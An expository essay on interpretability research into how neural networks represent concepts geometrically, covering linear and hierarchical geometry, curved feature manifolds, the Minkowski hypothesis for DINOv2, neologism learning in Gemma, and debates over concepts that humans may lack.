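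How often facts appear in the training text also seems to affect whether a model represents them linearly. Merullo and colleagues found that a linear map could take a model from countries to their capitals, but not from companies to their chief executives, which occur together less often in text. Earlier work had found that models knew both kinds of fact well. Requiring a straight direction for interpretability is therefore too narrow, because it would exclude the circle of weekdays, which most people find easy to follow.

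### Concepts with corners

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) extended the linear hypothesis to categories in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. They represent each attribute, such as "is a mammal" or "is a bird", as a vector with a definite length. A category with several values is then the convex hull of their vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all. For example, a category with the values mammal, bird, reptile and fish is a tetrahedron.

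In this account, hierarchy takes the form of right angles. A language model's final layer gives each word y a vector g(y), and the odds of one word against another depend only on

h · (g(dog) − g(owl)).

Adding an "animal" vector to h should make animal words more likely without favouring "dog" over "owl". The vector must therefore be perpendicular to g(dog) − g(owl), and to the difference between any other two animals.

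Park and colleagues tested this on the language models Gemma-2B and LLaMA-3-8B, using WordNet, a database that arranges English words by kind. For Gemma they used 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories. They estimated each category's vector from some of its words, then projected other words onto it, scaled so that members should score 1 and non-members 0. Members not used in the estimate scored close to 1, and random words scored close to 0. The pattern disappeared when they shuffled the word vectors.

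The corners and right angles are weaker evidence than these scores. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* describes the same polytopes for random, meaningless categories. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, which is very unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random vectors in such a space are also nearly perpendicular to each other. After the rescaling that Park and colleagues use, even the word vectors of an untrained model show the same geometry.

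Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, make a more specific prediction. They assume that words close together in WordNet's hierarchy tend to appear near each other in text. Take bird, fish, flower and tree, and let the strength of association be 1 between a word and itself, 0.4 within animals or within plants, and 0.1 between an animal and a plant. The main patterns in this table, strongest first, are:

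| Pattern over bird, fish, flower, tree | Strength (eigenvalue) | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.6 | nothing |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 | 1.2 | animals from plants |
| 1, −1, 0, 0 | 0.6 | birds from fish |
| 0, 0, 1, −1 | 0.6 | flowers from trees |

Nava and Wyart found that broad divisions come before fine ones in word2vec, a simple method that computes word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma 2B. They conclude that hierarchical geometry is real but need not come from a special mechanism for hierarchies. So a researcher can know a representation's shape, and even where it came from, without knowing how the model uses it.

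Park and colleagues' theory also covers only the final layer. Lee and colleagues note that probes and interventions usually work best in the middle layers, and that nobody has explained why.

### Features on curves

Years, dates and hues have an order and distances between them that a single direction or a few corners cannot fully represent. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) define a feature as any set of values with distances between them. They assume that each value has its own unit vector in latent space and that the vector changes smoothly with the value. Under these assumptions, a circle of values becomes a closed loop, which may be badly bent.

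They also assume that, for values close together, the dot product of the two vectors u and v is a function g of the squared distance between the values. Since g(0) = 1,

|u − v|² = 2 − 2u·v ≈ −2g′(0) × (distance between the values)².

Each small step between values therefore becomes √(−2g′(0)) times as long in latent space, and so does every path made up of such steps. Measuring along the curve thus recovers the distances between values, apart from the choice of unit, however much the curve bends.

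In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the vectors for the years 1900 to 1999 lie along a curve in almost perfect chronological order, but recent years are further apart. Modell and colleagues placed each year at log(2019 − year), using the year of GPT-2's release, and found a correlation of 0.99 between distances on this scale and distances in the model. On this scale, the step from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the step from 1900 to 1910. They chose the scale after even spacing had failed, so the close fit describes the data well but was not predicted in advance. For dates of the year in an OpenAI text-embedding model, distances around a loop matched the calendar with a correlation of 0.97. The evidence for colours was weaker.

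People can understand a timeline that gives the recent past more space than a calendar does, once someone has described it to them. This favours the view that regular geometry is enough, at least for a feature whose values already have names.

Modell and colleagues suggest that networks bend lines because a weighted sum can compute more from a curve. The grocer's concept of unsaleable fruit, which is in two pieces on a straight scale of softness s (below 3 and above 7), shows how. If a network stores each fruit as the point (s, s²), the fruits lie on a parabola and the unsaleable ones satisfy

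s² − 10s + 21 > 0.

This is a straight cut through the plane, so the region on the unsaleable side is convex. Kiwis with softness 1 and 9 are now at (1, 1) and (9, 81). The point halfway between them, (5, 41), is also on the unsaleable side, but no kiwi is there. A kiwi of softness 5 is at (5, 25), on the saleable side. A concept can therefore be convex in a network's latent space but split into two pieces along the dimension people use.

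### The Minkowski Representation Hypothesis

Fel and colleagues propose another geometry, based on a study of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. DINOv2 divides an image into 256 patches and gives each one a vector of 768 numbers, called a token. It adds five tokens that do not belong to any patch. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on 1.4 million images. Its dictionary had 32,000 entries, about 8 of which were active for each token. The autoencoder reconstructed more than 88% of the variance in the activations.

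Several findings did not fit the picture of sparse, nearly perpendicular directions. The dictionary's directions were more similar to one another than random directions are. Some pairs pointed in nearly opposite directions and represented opposites, such as white and black shirts, so they look more like two ends of a quality dimension than separate features. Three entries, which recorded whether a patch was at the left, right or bottom, were active across the whole data set. The tokens of a single image also formed a smooth, low-dimensional cloud, even with position information removed.

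Some of this may come from the method. The researchers required every dictionary entry to be a weighted average of real activations, and they acknowledge that the activations may simply vary more in some directions than in others. They say that their findings go beyond the linear hypothesis, but not that they contradict it.

Their alternative is the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis. It begins with a large set of landmark points, called archetypes, divided into groups. Each group spans a convex shape with archetypes at its corners. A token is a sum of contributions from a few groups, each of which is a weighted average of that group's archetypes:

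x = Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢⱼaᵢⱼ, with every zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ zᵢⱼ = 1 for each active group i.

Here aᵢⱼ is archetype j of group i. A token might combine rabbit from the animals, brown from the colours and fluffy from the textures. The Minkowski sum of the shapes is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each shape.

The way attention works supports the hypothesis. An attention head lets a token collect information from other tokens. It computes a score for each of them, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the tokens' "value vectors". Such an average always lies in the convex hull of the vectors averaged. The network then applies a linear map to each head's output, which moves the corners of the hull but leaves the weights unchanged, and adds the results from all the heads.

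Suppose two heads work in a plane. After the linear maps, the first head has value vectors at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the second at (0, 0) and (2, 2). For a certain token, the first head's weights are ½, ¼ and ¼, and the second's are ¼ and ¾:

- first head: ½(0, 0) + ¼(4, 0) + ¼(0, 4) = (1, 1)
- second head: ¼(0, 0) + ¾(2, 2) = (1.5, 1.5)
- sum: (2.5, 2.5)

The first head's output is always in a triangle, and the second's is always on a line segment. Their sum is always in the pentagon formed by sliding the triangle along the segment, which has corners at (0, 0), (4, 0), (6, 2), (2, 6) and (0, 4).

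This argument doesn't establish the full hypothesis. A head computes its value vectors from each image, so the corners move from one image to the next, while the hypothesis requires fixed archetypes. Every head also contributes to every token, but under the hypothesis only a few groups are active at once. Finally, a full layer adds the heads' output to the token's previous vector and then applies a nonlinear step that can bend the shape.

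### The evidence from DINOv2

Fel and colleagues report three signs in favour of the hypothesis, which they call preliminary because other geometries could produce them too. First, they compared two routes between pairs of tokens. A straight line soon left the region where real tokens lie, while a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to it, as expected of a path made of real tokens. The straight-line result doesn't fit a single sum of convex shapes filled with tokens, because that sum would itself be convex and the line would stay inside it. Fel and colleagues allow different groups to be active for different inputs, so the tokens occupy a union of several shapes, which need not be convex. However, the curved manifolds of Modell and colleagues would also explain the result.

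They also rebuilt tokens as weighted averages of a few archetypes, which were themselves weighted averages of real tokens. With just ten archetypes per image, the error was lower than the sparse autoencoder's. This is impressive for such a restrictive method, but it fits new archetypes to every image, while the autoencoder uses one dictionary for all images. Since an image's tokens form a low-dimensional cloud, other methods that adapt to each image might do just as well.

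Finally, archetypes tended to be active together in distinct blocks, as expected if they belong to groups. The blocks do not show that one group stands for colour and another for texture.

Even if the hypothesis is true, one layer's activations don't reveal the separate contributions. The token at (2.5, 2.5) in the example could also be the sum of (0.5, 0.5) from the first head and (2, 2) from the second. The shapes are ambiguous too. Fel and colleagues point out that a rectangle is the sum of a horizontal segment and a vertical one, but also of two shorter horizontal segments and the same vertical one.

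The hexagon with corners (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 2) and (0, 1) shows how much this can matter for interpretation. It is the sum of two triangles, one with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the other with corners (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). It is also the sum of three segments, which run from (0, 0) to (1, 0), from (0, 0) to (0, 1), and from (1, 0) to (0, 1). A researcher could therefore describe two categories with three kinds each or three dimensions with two ends each, and either description would be right about which activations are possible.

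Fel and colleagues suggest resolving the ambiguity with attention weights and earlier layers. Anyone with full access to the network can determine what each head contributed, but that contribution may not correspond to anything a person would call a domain.

### Are the shapes conceptual spaces?

Fel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a way to put Gärdenfors's theory into practice, with convex shapes as concepts and archetypes as prototypes. The resemblance is limited, because attention produces convex hulls by averaging, even in a network with random weights. Finding these hulls is therefore not evidence that a network has learned natural concepts.

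The convex shape is the range of everything a head can output, which doesn't imply that the tokens for rabbits fill a convex part of that range. A prototype usually lies inside its concept's region, with less typical cases around it, while an archetype is at a corner, so the most typical rabbit need not be the most extreme one.

The mechanism does not sort heads by domain either. One head could mix colour with texture, and several heads could jointly represent colour. Something else has to pick out the human dimensions, as with the blends of size and colour that unlabelled images cannot rule out. To support the domain requirement, researchers would have to show that one contribution changes with an object's colour and stays the same when its texture or kind changes. Fel and colleagues say the structure of individual heads still has to be tested, and they do not claim to have identified what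 each head represents.

### Shape without content

A critic can object that someone who knows only a shape does not know what it represents. Thomas Fel, in the Kempner Institute's *A Beautiful Puzzle*, compares a vision model to a glass box: "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet." Modell and colleagues found loops for both hues and dates, and a loop alone does not show which of the two it represents. Even a researcher who knows that seven evenly spaced points on a circle are the days of the week cannot tell from the circle which point is Monday, because it looks the same after seven different rotations, with or without a reflection.

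Defenders of this position reply that it rests on interventions as well as shape. A researcher can give the model the word "Monday", find its position on the circle, move the activation to the next point and check whether the model now answers as if it had been given "Tuesday". Knowing the shape makes such interventions more precise. Goodfire's *Neural Geometry* reports that moving activations along a curved manifold changes behaviour more cleanly than pushing them in a straight line. Fel and colleagues expect steering towards an archetype to have a natural stopping point, which could explain why pushing harder along a direction eventually stops helping.

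Some researchers go further and say that a concept consists of its relations. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) cites Hu and colleagues, who argue that stable relational structure makes a concept what it is and demonstrated this for numbers. The circle of weekdays shows that these relations must extend beyond the feature itself, because Monday differs from Thursday through its links to other things, such as the start of the working week.

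This reply connects the shape to inputs and outputs that people can already describe, such as words, dates or infrared readings. It therefore needs human terms for the inputs and outputs, but not for the steps between them. In practice, researchers often need human terms for those steps too. To run Modell and colleagues' tests, someone must first propose a distance, which is easy for dates but hard for emotions. Modell and colleagues also think a model could use distances that match no existing human understanding of the feature.

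## The case that models may have concepts people lack

If a model uses distances that match no human understanding of a feature, people might learn the model's way of sorting things, as children learn to tell volume from height. A concept they can learn counts against the domain requirement only if "human" dimensions exclude those that people could still acquire. If nobody could ever learn the concept, part of the model would remain uninterpretable in at least one sense, however regular its geometry.

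### New words for a model's concepts

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect even concepts that seem shared to turn out to differ. One of their examples is the 37th move in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised experts, and AlphaGo won. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the move reflected a general pattern that nobody has yet identified. They note that researchers have already taught chess grandmasters some concepts from the program AlphaZero.

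They want researchers to coin words for such concepts, partly because familiar labels mislead. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", a single neuron whose activation tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative. The label encourages people to assume the neuron will match the human concept in cases they haven't tested, which a new name would not do. A good word must also be neither too specific nor too general. A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would hardly ever apply, and "thing" applies so widely that it conveys almost nothing.

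Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough. But they argue that people without the word "house" would have to repeat its definition every time, and couldn't form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This claim is weaker than the one in their title, because it allows that existing vocabulary may be enough to say what a model's concept is, though too clumsy to work with.

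To give a new word w a meaning, they add it to a language model's vocabulary with its own vector E and keep every other number in the model fixed. They then collect prompts x that contain the word, each with a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, and choose the E that minimises the average of a loss

L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

which falls as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The word comes to stand for whatever separates the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Since nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

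Hewitt and colleagues first used this method to teach the language model Gemma new words for two human concepts, keeping to a requested length and variety. When they asked for long answers, the original model never kept to the requested length, but it did so much more often with the new word. When they asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it favoured 5 and 7 so heavily that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word for variety greatly improved the model's chances.

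Another experiment went in the reverse direction, from model to people. Gemma scored its own answers, and its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question became the preferred and rejected responses. The word learned from these pairs stands for what Gemma rates as good. In this sense of "good", a request for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe produced effusive prose, and a request for an "extremely not good" one produced a refusal. Gemma gave the two kinds of answer average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5. A person can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals lower scores, but that is easy to say in ordinary English.

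### Asking a model what a new word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more fully on a later Gemma model. They trained a word for each of seven concepts, with 2,100 examples per word. If b is the model's ordinary behaviour, t is the behaviour in the training examples and x is the behaviour with the new word, the word closes a share

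(x − b)/(t − b)

of the gap. Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences, for instance, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of this gap, which leaves answers of about two sentences.

The researchers then prompted Gemma to define the words. The training data contained no descriptions of them, yet its definition of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers tested such definitions by putting them into the prompt in place of the words and measuring how much of the gap they closed. They also tested single-word synonyms that Gemma generated.

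| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

Figures above 100% mean that the behaviour was more extreme than in the training examples. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model than Gemma, wrote the final descriptions from Gemma's answers to twelve questions, so their success may be partly due to Gemini.

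Some of the synonyms make little sense to a person. In an informal trial, Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65% of the gap. The same request cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Although the word is strange, the concept is brevity, which anyone who hears about the effect can understand and use.

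In all seven cases the researchers knew what the word was supposed to mean before they trained it. They came closer to an unfamiliar concept with a word for answers that have a higher average probability under Gemini than a reference answer does. Gemma gave such answers 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word, and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead. People can define this property and ask for it, but they presumably can't tell which of two answers has it by reading them.

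### Teaching the interpreter

*Neologism Learning* changes what the model can understand, but for a person to gain a concept from a model, the person has to change too. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) treats people's own concepts as "understandable by definition". According to the paper, a person and a machine can communicate if the name of a human concept keeps its meaning when applied to a machine concept. If a machine concept has no human counterpart, no existing human name fits it, so people must either do without it or acquire a new concept.

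In *Position*, Ayonrinde (2025) proposes "concept enrichment", which uses a model's representations to teach people new and useful concepts. A good explanation has to be faithful to the model, understandable to the person and well communicated, and he thinks interpretability researchers focus mainly on faithfulness. Concept enrichment has two forms, Pre-Explanation Learning and Mechanistic Socratic Explanation. As the names suggest, the first can teach concepts before the explanation, and the second can teach them through questions and answers. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a condition from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that a new concept must be close enough to what people already know for them to learn it with help.

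An explanation can sound clear without improving people's performance, so teaching needs to be tested. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) use a demanding test, in which an "ultra-strong" learning system must teach people what it has learned well enough to measurably improve their performance. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *LLM-Generated Explanations Do Not Suffice for Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. Passing this test would still leave some doubt, since a student can get the right answers by a different rule from the teacher's.

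### Distinctions without a translation

A model might also contain distinctions that no lesson could convey. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, use the term "xeno-representations" for distinctions that a model uses and for which no adequate human concept exists. Let M be all the distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H the ones that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. The xeno-representations are the remainder, X, so that

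M = H ∪ X and H ∩ X = ∅.

A distinction can be new or odd without being a concept people lack. Mermaids are fictional, but anyone who knows about people and fish can understand the idea. Similarly, one invented feature makes distant words more likely to share a letter, which is arbitrary but easy to state.

A harder invented case is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music, an exception that changes how a legal rule reads, a late branch that changes a program's result, and a picture whose apparent subject turns out to be part of the background. A person might call this "overturned expectation", but the model may group the cases by something more specific. Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They accept that any two vectors have a midpoint and that it matters only if the model uses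 it. It could be a point that no input ever reaches, like the midpoint between the two unsaleable kiwis on the parabola.

They do not report finding any xeno-representation, but they give reasons to look for one. Training on human text and human ratings favours human categories, but it does not require every intermediate step of a computation to use them. This bias may be weaker when AI agents train with one another. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment by Kottur and colleagues in which agents invented a code that worked almost perfectly but was hard for people to interpret. Lee, Cho and Kiela found that agents that began with human language drifted away from it when training rewarded only success at a task. However, these results are about the agents' messages, and a code that people can't read can still stand for ordinary things.

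Pierucci and colleagues propose three tests for a candidate:

- Researchers can find the same structure again across a defined range of contexts.
- Changing the structure changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- Attempts to say what it means give weak or shifting answers, while the structure itself stays stable.

For the second test, they want researchers to compare any effect with the effects of random changes of the same size, then confirm it on fresh data with a procedure fixed in advance. These precautions guard against mistaking general disruption or a chance result for a real feature.

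The third test is much weaker, because a bad description produces the same result as a missing concept. Researchers who probed the Othello model only for black and white stones would have found a stable structure that fitted those labels poorly. The structure is easy to describe in terms of whether each stone belongs to the player to move. A candidate could also be a blend of several familiar concepts. Pierucci and colleagues grant that a feature with a clear causal role may later turn out to have an ordinary interpretation. The tests can therefore identify features that nobody can describe yet, but they can't establish that those features are impossible to describe.

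Even a true xeno-representation could be interpretable in some ways. Researchers might be able to predict it, control it and explain its role in the computation, but lack an adequate account of what it represents. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that understanding a representation need not require translating it into a familiar concept, which brings them close to the view that regular geometry is enough for interpretability.

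### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues support the possibility of xeno-representations with an argument about the sizes of infinite sets. It compares the distinctions that are possible in a latent space with the descriptions that people could give:

1. If each number in an activation vector can be any real number, a layer has infinitely many possible states.
2. Any set of states counts as a property, because it separates the states inside it from those outside.
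3. People describe properties with finite strings of symbols, such as sentences, equations or code. One can put all these strings in a single list, the shortest first and those of equal length in alphabetical order.
4. Each string describes at most one property, so the describable properties also form a list, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on.
5. Now pick a different state for each place in the list, z₁, z₂, z₃ and so on. Define a new property that includes z₁ if P₁ excludes it and excludes z₁ if P₁ includes it, and treat z₂ and P₂, z₃ and P₃, and all the rest in the same way.

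The new property differs from every property on the list for at least one state, so it is not on the list and has no finite description. This is Georg Cantor's diagonal argument, which also implies that properties without a finite description vastly outnumber those with one.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with neural networks. The same steps, applied to positions on a ruler instead of states, show that most sets of positions have no finite description, yet that doesn't put rulers beyond human understanding. Pierucci and colleagues themselves say that most of these properties are arbitrary divisions of the space, and that only experiments can show which ones a trained model uses.

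A further problem is that no network stored on a computer can compute a property that has no finite description. The network's weights and the program that runs them are themselves a finite description. Any distinction the network computes, such as the set of states from which later layers output "ripe", therefore has a finite description too, though it may be very long.

Real networks also store numbers with limited precision, so they have only a finite number of states. With N states there are 2ᴺ properties, and one can describe each by listing its members. Pierucci and colleagues conclude that the gap then becomes one of length. Suppose each activation takes one of 256 values and each character of a description carries 8 bits. A typical property then needs a description of about N/8 characters:

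| Activations | States (N) | Characters for a typical property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 32 |
| 2 | 65,536 | 8,192 |
| 3 | about 16.8 million | about 2.1 million |
| 10 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1.5 × 10²³ |

By comparison, a model with four billion weights of 16 bits each fits into eight billion characters. It can't compute a typical property of even ten activations, so the distinctions it does draw are simple by this standard. Eight billion characters is still far more than anyone could take in. We can't tell by counting whether a particular feature has a description short enough for a person to use, which is the important question.

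In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) give a reason to expect that some descriptions will be short. They argue that understanding observations partly means compressing them into a concise form from which one could reproduce or predict them. A network that does well on new inputs has found regularities in its training data, so there is something to compress. But a description that is short in terms of the network's own features may be long in human words. New words of the kind Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim propose would help most in such cases.

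### Where researchers look

If models use many unfamiliar distinctions, it is odd that researchers keep finding familiar ones such as refusal, sentiment and truth. Pierucci and colleagues compare this to Enrico Fermi's question of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. Their answer is that researchers look mostly for distinctions they already have words for. Training a probe requires labelled examples, and researchers usually find a direction for steering a model by comparing inputs that differ in a property they have chosen. The method Network Dissection matches the units of a vision network against a fixed list of objects, parts, textures and colours. Even when a method needs no labels, researchers often judge its results by whether people can label them.

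Suppose a model has 500 familiar features and 500 unfamiliar ones, and a method finds 90% of the familiar ones but only 5% of the unfamiliar ones. About 95% of the features it finds (450 of 475) would be familiar. A method that finds both kinds equally well would give the same percentage in a model where 95% of the features were familiar, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the discoveries alone. The search-bias argument therefore removes a reason to think that unfamiliar features are rare, without giving a reason to think that they are common.

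An unbiased search would be equally likely to find a feature whether or not people had a concept for it. Leaving out human labels isn't enough to make a search unbiased. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that every search relies on some theory, and they use sparse autoencoders as their example. Sparse autoencoders look for directions of which only a few are active at once, and common versions also rely on the assumption that a feature is rarely both weakly active and important. Locatello's proof about unlabelled data showed that the search can't work without some such assumption. Sparse autoencoders are therefore biased towards features with a certain geometry, rather than towards features people have words for. They will undercount unfamiliar features if those tend to have a different geometry from familiar ones, and nobody knows whether they do.

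A more realistic aim is to delay labelling a model's structures. Pierucci and colleagues want researchers to choose structures because they are stable and affect the model, and only then ask what they mean. Biologists have done something similar with canary song. The network TweetyBERT learned to pick out notes, syllables and phrases from unlabelled recordings, so researchers can study these units before they know what they mean to a canary.

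Such a search would give a better estimate if researchers used several methods with different assumptions, counted the features they couldn't label, and reported how much of the model's behaviour the labelled ones explain. Ease of labelling is a poor guide to importance. Pierucci and colleagues cite Menon and colleagues, who found sparse-autoencoder directions that matched interpretable properties of the input but had little effect on the computation.

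Even then, people would still have to choose which effects to measure. One of Pierucci and colleagues' hypothetical features makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". A researcher who measured only refusals and factual accuracy would conclude that this feature did nothing.

### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson questioned whether the idea of a radically foreign set of concepts makes sense. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973), he attacked the claim that people or cultures could organise experience by different schemes, with truth relative to each. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he identified a scheme with a set of languages that speakers can translate into one another. On this definition, two schemes differ only if translation between them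 fails.

Davidson first considered the claim that a creature speaks a language of which nobody could translate a single sentence. He argued that any evidence that its noises cannot be translated at all is equally evidence that they are not a language. He rejected the reply that the creature's sentences are still true, or fit its experience. Fitting experience, he argued, adds nothing to being true, and we cannot understand truth in a language apart from translation, because we have to use our own words to state the conditions under which a foreign sentence is true.

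Davidson then turned to partial failure of translation. A ketch and a yawl are similar two-masted boats. If a ketch sails past and a friend says "Look at that handsome yawl", the friend may have misjudged the boat or may use "yawl" differently. To interpret the friend, we have to assume that most of what the friend believes is true. Given that assumption, we can explain the remark by a different belief or a different concept, and Davidson held that no evidence forces us to choose one over the other. He concluded that partial failure makes the idea of a different conceptual scheme no clearer than complete failure does.

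The objection to calling something in a network a concept is that nobody has grounds to do so if they can't say what it is a concept of. Pierucci and colleagues could reply that, unlike with a sentence, researchers can find a feature in a network, change it and measure the effects before they interpret it. A follower of Davidson can answer that this shows the feature is a cause but doesn't yet show it is a concept. By Pierucci and colleagues' own definition, a representation also has to track some regularity. Researchers might be able to show that a feature does this without naming the regularity. If a second network could learn to predict from the inputs alone when the feature will be active, and did so for new inputs, the inputs would contain something for the feature to track.

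Xeno-representations are also a case of partial failure of translation. A language model answers in English that people understand, and many of its features match human concepts, so it shares a large background with us. Davidson allowed that a larger shared background makes the remaining differences clearer. Researchers can also run a network on thousands of chosen inputs and alter one structure at a time, which they can't do with a person. These tests help researchers judge whether the network has a mistaken belief or a different concept, although Davidson claimed that no amount of evidence forces either answer.

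A third reply is that translation may include teaching people a new word. English has no word for the Dutch *gezelligheid*, a kind of warmth and cosiness in company, but English speakers can learn it from a description and some examples. If this counts as translation, Davidson's argument would exclude only concepts that no extension of human language could express, so it does not conflict with Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who want people to extend their language.

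The philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that even this excludes too much. He imagined people whose minds never develop beyond the age of nine. They could not grasp the theory of relativity, and a philosopher among them would be wrong to say that concepts beyond their reach made no sense. A defender of Davidson can point out that the example depends on people like us, who understand relativity and can see what the others are missing. Nobody could see what is missing if all people lacked a concept. Still, it would be surprising if adult minds had no similar limits.

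### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish machine concepts that people lack but could learn, given effort and good explanations, from those people could never understand. They use the term "alien concepts" only for the second kind, and only when the concepts matter to the model's computation. This definition is narrower than one that includes any feature for which people have no ready concept. Their Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that alien concepts are few or absent. In its strong form, people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class". The weak form replaces "everything" with "most".

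Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the principle to the fact that any universal computer can simulate any other, whatever their designs, given enough time and memory. They suggest that some minds may be universal explainers in a similar way, an idea they take from the physicist David Deutsch. People have limited memory and attention, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow them concise explanations, notes, tools and as much time as they need.

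With enough paper and time, a person could simulate a network by carrying out every multiplication by hand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi insist that complete knowledge of a network at this level is not understanding. The principle therefore needs a standard of understanding stricter than simulation, as well as a definition of the complexity class. They leave both to future work and offer no argument that the principle is true.

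They argue instead that mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain networks through their internal mechanisms, can't succeed unless at least the weak form of the principle holds. This is a reason to test the principle but not to believe it. Pierucci and colleagues would also disagree that everything depends on it, since they want researchers to monitor and constrain features that nobody can interpret yet.

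The strong form is hard to refute because that would require showing that people could never understand a particular feature, and repeated failure to understand it shows only that they haven't so far. The weak form is easier to test. Researchers could measure what share of a model's behaviour people can explain, and whether that share keeps rising or levels off as they learn new concepts.

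## Whether networks recover human perceptual domains such as colour and taste

People can most easily explain the parts of a model that match concepts they already have. Perceptual domains are a good place to look for such a match, because psychologists have measured how people judge colours, tones and tastes. Shaikh and colleagues built human-like structure into a network for colour and shape. If a language model trained only on text arranges colours as people do, such structure can also appear without anyone building it in.

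### Comparing a model's similarities with people's

Activation vectors and human judgments have no units in common, so researchers compare the relations between items. They record how different each pair of items is for people and for the model, which gives two tables called dissimilarity matrices. The human values come from similarity ratings or from how often people confuse one item with another. For a model, a common choice is the cosine dissimilarity between two activation vectors,

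d = 1 − (h₁ · h₂) / (|h₁| |h₂|),

which is 0 if the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular.

Here are invented values for four tastes. Rank 1 is the most similar pair, and tied pairs share the average of their ranks.

| Pair | People | Model | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sugar, salt | 11 | 0.100 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| acid, quinine | 11 | 0.100 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
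| sugar, quinine | 10 | 0.110 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| salt, acid | 10 | 0.110 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| sugar, acid | 14.9 | 0.149 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| salt, quinine | 14.9 | 0.149 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates the two columns of ranks. The average rank is 3.5, so people's ranks differ from it by 0, 0, −2, −2, 2 and 2, and the model's by −2, −2, 0, 0, 2 and 2. The products of these differences add up to 8, and the squared differences in each column add up to 16, so the correlation is 8/16 = 0.5.

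Researchers can also compare maps made by multidimensional scaling, which places the items on a plane so that the distances between them match the dissimilarities as closely as possible. People's map of the four tastes is a rectangle 11 units wide and 10 high, and the model's is 0.100 wide and 0.110 high. Procrustes analysis brings both maps to the same size, turns or flips one to fit the other, and measures the remaining mismatch. These two maps score 0.995 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit. The rank correlation is much lower because the model reverses the order of pairs that are almost equally far apart. A model can therefore reproduce the broad layout of a domain while getting finer comparisons wrong.

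### Early results

In 2021 the evidence for colour was statistically clear but modest. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared three language models' vectors for 18 common English colour terms with the colours' positions in CIELab. When they averaged each term's vectors over sentences from the web, the best layer of BERT reached a rank correlation of 0.26 (Kendall's τ, which is usually lower than the correlation in the example above). Shuffling the colours removed the effect. Terms that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched people's colour space less well.

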